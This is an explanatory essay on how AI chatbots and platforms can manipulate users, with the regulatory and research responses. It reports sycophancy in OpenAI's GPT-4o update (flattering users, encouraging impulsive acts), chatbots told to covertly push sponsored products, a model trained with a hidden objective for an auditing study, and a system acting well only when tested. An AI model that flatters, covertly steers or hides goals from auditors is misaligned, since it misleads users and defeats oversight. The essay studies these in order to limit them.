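There is little public evidence that the adverts sell much. Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* reported in September that advertisers still found them promising but unproven. One agency executive said the return on investment "just hasn't been there for the most part." Advertisers' uncertainty after seven months is consistent with Lewis and Rao's finding that returns on advertising are hard to measure.

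In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business and that users can talk to after clicking its advert. OpenAI is testing them with businesses including the furniture retailer Wayfair. According to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*, the agents are clearly labelled and kept separate from the user's original chat. Advertisers can also let AI adapt the text of an ordinary advert to the conversation above it.

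In the e-book experiment, displaying sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to sell them made a large difference. An advert under an answer resembles the sponsored display, while a Sponsored Agent may come to resemble the chatbot that was told to sell. A user who clicks on "Chat with us" at least knows whom she is talking to, but labels gave the book buyers little protection. OpenAI's promise of independent answers applies to ChatGPT, not to what a retailer's agent says.

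Other companies have set different limits. Google said in May 2025 that adverts in AI Mode, its conversational search, might appear below answers or within them. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI, except those on sensitive subjects such as health and religion, to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no adverts.

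### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A chatbot can steer people without any advertiser. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon posted examples of it praising foolish or dangerous plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users.

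OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some replies more than others. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, so this explanation is an informed guess.

The checks before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The company said the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

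OpenAI's account is strong evidence that training on approval can produce a manipulative product by accident, since the company had no reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. It agrees with the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which the harm also came from training for good ratings. OpenAI described how the model behaved but did not measure what users did as a result, so we don't know how many acted on its encouragement.

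### The trials over addictive design

Thousands of American families, schools and local governments are suing social media companies over product designs that the plaintiffs say addict children. They blame features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that the feed never ends. The companies deny that they designed these features to addict young people.

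The first two verdicts came within a day of each other, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. Since then, most of the leading cases have ended in settlements:

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State of New Mexico | A jury found Meta liable for harm to children on 24 March 2026. The combined penalty was $942 million. |
| K.G.M., a young woman in Los Angeles | A jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on 25 March and awarded $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled. |
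| R.K.C., due for trial in August | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled. The plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta. |
| 52 attorneys general | In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion and change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. |
| S.J. and K.D.B., two teenagers | All four companies settled, the last of them on 2 November. |

The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports most of these outcomes. Not all of them are final. A judge refused in June to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported an appeal in July. About $5 billion of Meta's payment to the states depends on whether the states reach similar deals with its competitors, according to *Snapchat settles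 with two teens during trial* (2026).

In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a still larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about their data, in a separate case related to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal. The order concerns deception about privacy, not whether feeds are addictive.

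The Los Angeles verdict is evidence about one person. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had more likely than not harmed her, and it heard far more about her life than a survey would record. But lawyers picked her case from thousands, and a verdict can't show how often the same design harms other children.

Settlements are even harder to interpret. Sources close to Meta told AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times report, that the company had settled with the two teenagers for business reasons. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg for the amount and puts pending injury cases at about 9,800. With that many cases, a company might settle to avoid another bad verdict even if it thought it would probably win. The settlements also spared the heads of Meta, Instagram and Snap from testifying at that trial and kept internal documents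 out of public view, possibly including the companies' own tests of what autoplay and infinite scroll do.

Researchers outside the companies have some evidence that product design and poor self-control increase use. In a small controlled experiment by Brennan Schaffner and colleagues, Netflix users who were asked to turn off autoplay watched less. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants given a tool for limiting their own screen time cut their use of the most tempting apps by about 16%, although nothing forced them to set a limit. From this and other results, the researchers estimated that poor self-control accounts for 31% of social media use.

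That estimate would mean that a large minority of people's scrolling is unwanted by their own standards. It relies on a mathematical model of habit and covers adults, whereas most of the lawsuits concern people who started using the apps as children.

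## Rules and safeguards, and how well they work

The cases against Amazon and Meta ended in large settlements, but only after the products had reached millions of people. Lawmakers and companies have also tried to limit manipulation in advance, but few of their safeguards have been properly tested. Some ban particular techniques, while others remove the motive for using them or help people resist.

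### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a handful of practices, including two that involve manipulation. These two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating them.

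The broader ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that companies sell, supply or use in the EU. It prohibits a system only if the system meets all of the conditions on technique, effect on behaviour and resulting harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets each condition. This interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

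The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's first example of a subliminal technique is an image that flashes by too quickly to notice consciously, the form of influence with the weakest evidence behind it. A purposefully manipulative technique, such as playing background sounds that make people anxious, aims to influence them in a way that undermines their free choice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

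The rule covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, according to the Act's preamble in the European Commission's *Recital 29*. This puts the law closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to Susser's. Nobody has to intend the manipulation either, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because its training rewards users' approval, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did in simulation. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

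The technique must also distort people's behaviour by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators need not prove that this has happened, only that the system is likely to cause it. They normally consider the average person in the group the system affects, but they can consider a particular individual if the system tailors its messages.

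Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

The narrower ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would apply to a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing until their health suffers, or to software that aims adverts for predatory loans at poor neighbourhoods. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, but they still have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely. To be banned, a companion app that exploited loneliness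 would have to meet the conditions of the broader ban.

### A chatbot that sells a slightly worse toothpaste

Suppose Ana asks a shopping chatbot to recommend a toothpaste. The maker of the $7 tube has paid the chatbot's owner, who has told the chatbot to promote that tube without letting customers notice. The tube is slightly worse than the $3 one, but Ana buys it. Here is how Article 5(1)(a) would probably apply:

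| Condition | Whether the chatbot meets it |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably. The chatbot hides its reason for recommending the tube, and the Commission notes that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead. |
| Distorted behaviour | Probably. Similar instructions raised the share of people choosing a sponsored e-book from 22% to 41%. |
| Significant harm | Almost certainly not. Ana loses about $4. |

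The chatbot therefore seems to fall outside the ban. If it did the same to 10 million customers, they would lose $40 million between them, but the ban still might not apply. The European Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but says the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". This most likely means that more victims can make a serious harm worse but can't make a trivial harm serious. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

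Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and they designed their tests of Gemini to detect effects below the Act's threshold. They also consider manipulation harmful in itself, even when it fails, but the Act does not ban it for that reason alone.

Repeated small losses to the same person are more likely to count as significant, since the preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. If Ana bought ten things a week through the chatbot and lost $4 on each, she would lose about $2,080 a year, which a regulator could reasonably call significant.

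Ana has better protection under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005. It bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, whether or not they cause significant harm. Since 2022 it has also specifically banned search results that hide paid placement. The toothpaste chatbot is probably illegal in the EU under ordinary consumer law rather than the AI Act.

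### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaking this rule. X had been selling a blue tick that suggested it had verified an account's owner, though it did little to check.

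Article 25 applies only to services that publish other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it would not cover a sales chatbot on a shop's own website. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Commission has used other parts of the Act against addictive design. In July 2026 it reached a preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

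On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new duties, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the text may change considerably. The proposal would:

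- ban fake countdowns and false claims that a product has almost sold out;
- stop free trials from turning into paid subscriptions unless the customer actively confirms;
- require companies to let people cancel online in a few steps;
- require companies to let users switch off features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay;
- restrict personalised advertising that targets children or exploits people's vulnerabilities.

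It would keep the general ban on unfair practices and the rules on misleading omissions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. The toothpaste chatbot would presumably still be illegal.

The Commission estimates that manipulative tactics appear on more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps and cost consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is about €23 for each person in the EU, and the AI Act's ban doesn't cover small, widespread losses of this kind. Mathur and colleagues found a much lower rate, 11%, in 2019, perhaps because the Commission used a broader definition and looked at popular sites.

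The rules on cancelling and free trials may matter more than the ban on fake countdowns, because in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, making it harder to say no worked much better than creating urgency.

The most disputed part of the proposal is the off switch for addictive features. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes several members of the European Parliament who object that users would have to turn the features off themselves. The Social Democrats want the features to be off unless a user turns them on. An optional tool helped the smartphone users in Allcott's study, but the researchers gave it to them directly, and far fewer people may find a switch in a settings menu.

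In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call for closer study of whether the proposal protects people well enough when prices are personalised or AI agents are involved. The question about AI agents could become more important. A rule against misleading the average consumer is hard to apply to a product page written to mislead a consumer's AI agent.

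### Unfairness and deception in US law

The FTC enforces a broad federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Hiding the fact that a recommendation was paid for would probably be deceptive. An FTC lawyer wrote in 2023 that people should know if a chatbot is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

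A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The $40 million that Ana and the other customers lost could therefore count in the United States even if it doesn't under the AI Act.

The FTC has limited power to act on a breach. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this law, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning refunds in court. It could seek a penalty in the Amazon case because a separate law covers online subscriptions. A company that secretly sold recommendations might have to stop but could still keep much of what it had earned.

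Several states have passed laws on chatbots that people use for company or support:

| State | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Utah (May 2025) | Mental-health chatbots must label any advert in a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. Their suppliers may not use what a person tells the chatbot to target adverts. |
| New York (November 2025) | Companion chatbots must tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not human. Operators need a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. |
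| California (January 2026) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and must remind children to take a break every three hours. Operators need a procedure for suicidal thoughts. |

The New York and California laws mainly deal with people who mistake a chatbot for a person or who are in crisis. They do little about companion chatbots that try to keep people talking. An early draft of the California law would have barred chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that ban before passing the law.

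There appears to be no published trial of the three-hourly reminders. The people who stayed for the extra message that De Freitas's AI companion offered presumably knew it was software, so a reminder might not have made a difference. Utah's law addresses commercial steering more directly. It relies partly on labels, which did little in the e-book experiment, but it also bars companies from using what people confide to choose what to sell them.

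### What AI companies have promised

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework listing the dangerous abilities they will test for before releasing a model. They disagree about whether the list should include manipulation.

DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, which it said built on its research into how AI manipulates people. A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale. If a model reaches that level, DeepMind reviews whether its safeguards are good enough for release. DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

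OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the framework's original categories in 2023, and its most dangerous level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which limit the framework to severe harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

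OpenAI has a reasonable case that persuasion differs from biological weapons. In Hackenburg's experiments, most of the AI's effect on people's opinions had faded months later. But OpenAI gave up a public commitment to measure persuasion before release and act on the result. DeepMind kept such a commitment, though its wording lets the company decide what counts as high stakes or severe.

The EU has partly filled the gap with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed. The code lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers should assess. However, a chatbot that persuaded millions of people to buy a slightly worse toothpaste would fall far below DeepMind's threshold. Routine checks before release probably matter more for that kind of influence. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would treat such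 behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Separating advice from sales

A company can remove the incentive for biased advice by separating its advertising business from the model that answers questions. The model would receive no information about which advertisers had paid, and its instructions and training would not favor sales.

The e-book experiment suggests that separation would prevent far more steering than a label does, because the chatbot had little influence until the researchers told it to sell. But the experiment tested only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could keep sponsors' names out of the instructions while still training its model on what leads to purchases.

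In 2013 the UK banned financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended. A 2014 review for the regulator found that sales of products that used to pay high commission had fallen. But advisers had to charge customers directly, which probably put off some people with little to invest. Banning adverts in chatbots would involve the same trade-off, because adverts pay for the free versions.

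### Outside audits

Customers can't check whether a company has kept its promise of separation, but an auditor might be able to. The simplest audit would be to read the chatbot's system instructions, the text a company gives a model before each conversation. This would have exposed the chatbot in the index-fund experiment, because its bad advice came from its instructions.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to raise claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. Publication helps only if the published text is what the model receives, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

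An auditor who read only the instructions would also miss any goal that a model had picked up in training. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. The study tested only one model, but it suggests that auditors need access to a company's training data or to the model's inner workings.

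A system might behave well only while it is being tested, which the European Commission's guidelines give as an example of a deceptive technique. Auditors could guard against this by sampling real conversations, if they could do so without exposing what people had said. They would then have to compare the recommendations with what sponsors had paid for, because in Shen's experiment, searching transcripts for manipulative tactics barely helped identify which conversations had changed people's beliefs.

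### Pointing out manipulation during a chat

Software could also alert people while a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this on 488 Americans. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief.

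About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. If a participant clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might gain from it. A summary tallied the manipulation across the whole conversation.

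| Measure | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief (0 to 100) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence in their own answer (0 to 100) | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Belief that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Belief that the advice was biased (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

DISARM cut the shift in belief by 78%, a difference of 12 points (confidence interval about 8 to 16 after adjusting for topic) and an effect size of 0.50. It worked much better than "Sponsored" labels and warnings about biased writing assistants. This may be because it pointed out particular phrases and identified a motive, while a label only discloses that somebody paid.

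The result has a serious limitation. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, so DISARM did not detect the manipulation on its own. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to provide this information.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11). Detection would have to improve before a browser extension could match the experiment's results, which show what accurate alerts could achieve.

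Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment can't show whether alerts would also discourage people from taking good advice, or what effect false alarms would have. Participants rated their beliefs straight after the conversation, and some may have reported a smaller shift because the interface had told them what the chatbot was doing. Even with the alerts, about 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. The researchers also worry that an interface like this could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot.

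### Warning people in advance

A warning before the conversation is easier to provide than an alert during it, and can be given without the chatbot's involvement. Psychologists have studied such warnings since the 1960s. In a method called inoculation, they show people a weak version of a misleading argument along with a rebuttal, to help them resist a stronger version later. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains that found average effect sizes of about 0.35 to 0.43 for warnings and inoculation.

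Most of that research deals with arguments researchers could predict, but a chatbot can change its approach mid-conversation. Teaching people to recognise general tactics might be more useful. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about tactics such as emotional language and false choices. The videos improved viewers' ability to recognise a tactic by about 5%, but the researchers did not measure whether viewers became harder to manipulate.

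People also have to believe that a warning applies to them. Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to spot adverts that relied on fake experts. The students became reliably more resistant only after the researchers showed them that such an advert had just fooled them. Since most people think adverts influence others more than themselves, a general warning about manipulative chatbots may persuade them mainly that other people should be careful.

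### The case against strict limits

Persuasion by chatbots can also benefit people. The index-fund chatbot improved people's decisions when it was instructed to promote the better provider. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A limit on how persuasive a model may be would have prevented these benefits too.

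A strict rule is hardest to apply in health, because good advice is often unwelcome. The European Commission accepts that a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, on the grounds that the benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. That seems sensible if the smoker has agreed to it, but it is harder to justify without consent, because the same argument would excuse manipulating anyone for their own good.

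Strict limits can also restrict free expression. American courts let governments ban misleading adverts, but they protect truthful ones, and they protect political argument even more strongly. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches. A ban on personalised persuasion might fail for the same reason. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide.

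Another objection is that nobody can reliably tell influence from help. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and beneficial to both sides, a standard many ordinary adverts don't meet. Even with a list of 17 tactics, Smith and her colleagues agreed only moderately on which replies used them. Designers of recommender systems had a similar problem when they tried to penalise harmful changes in preference but not welcome ones.

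Rules about payment avoid some of this difficulty. A regulator can find out whether a toothpaste company paid for a recommendation without deciding whether the chatbot was too persuasive. But these rules would not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, because no sponsor paid for the flattery.
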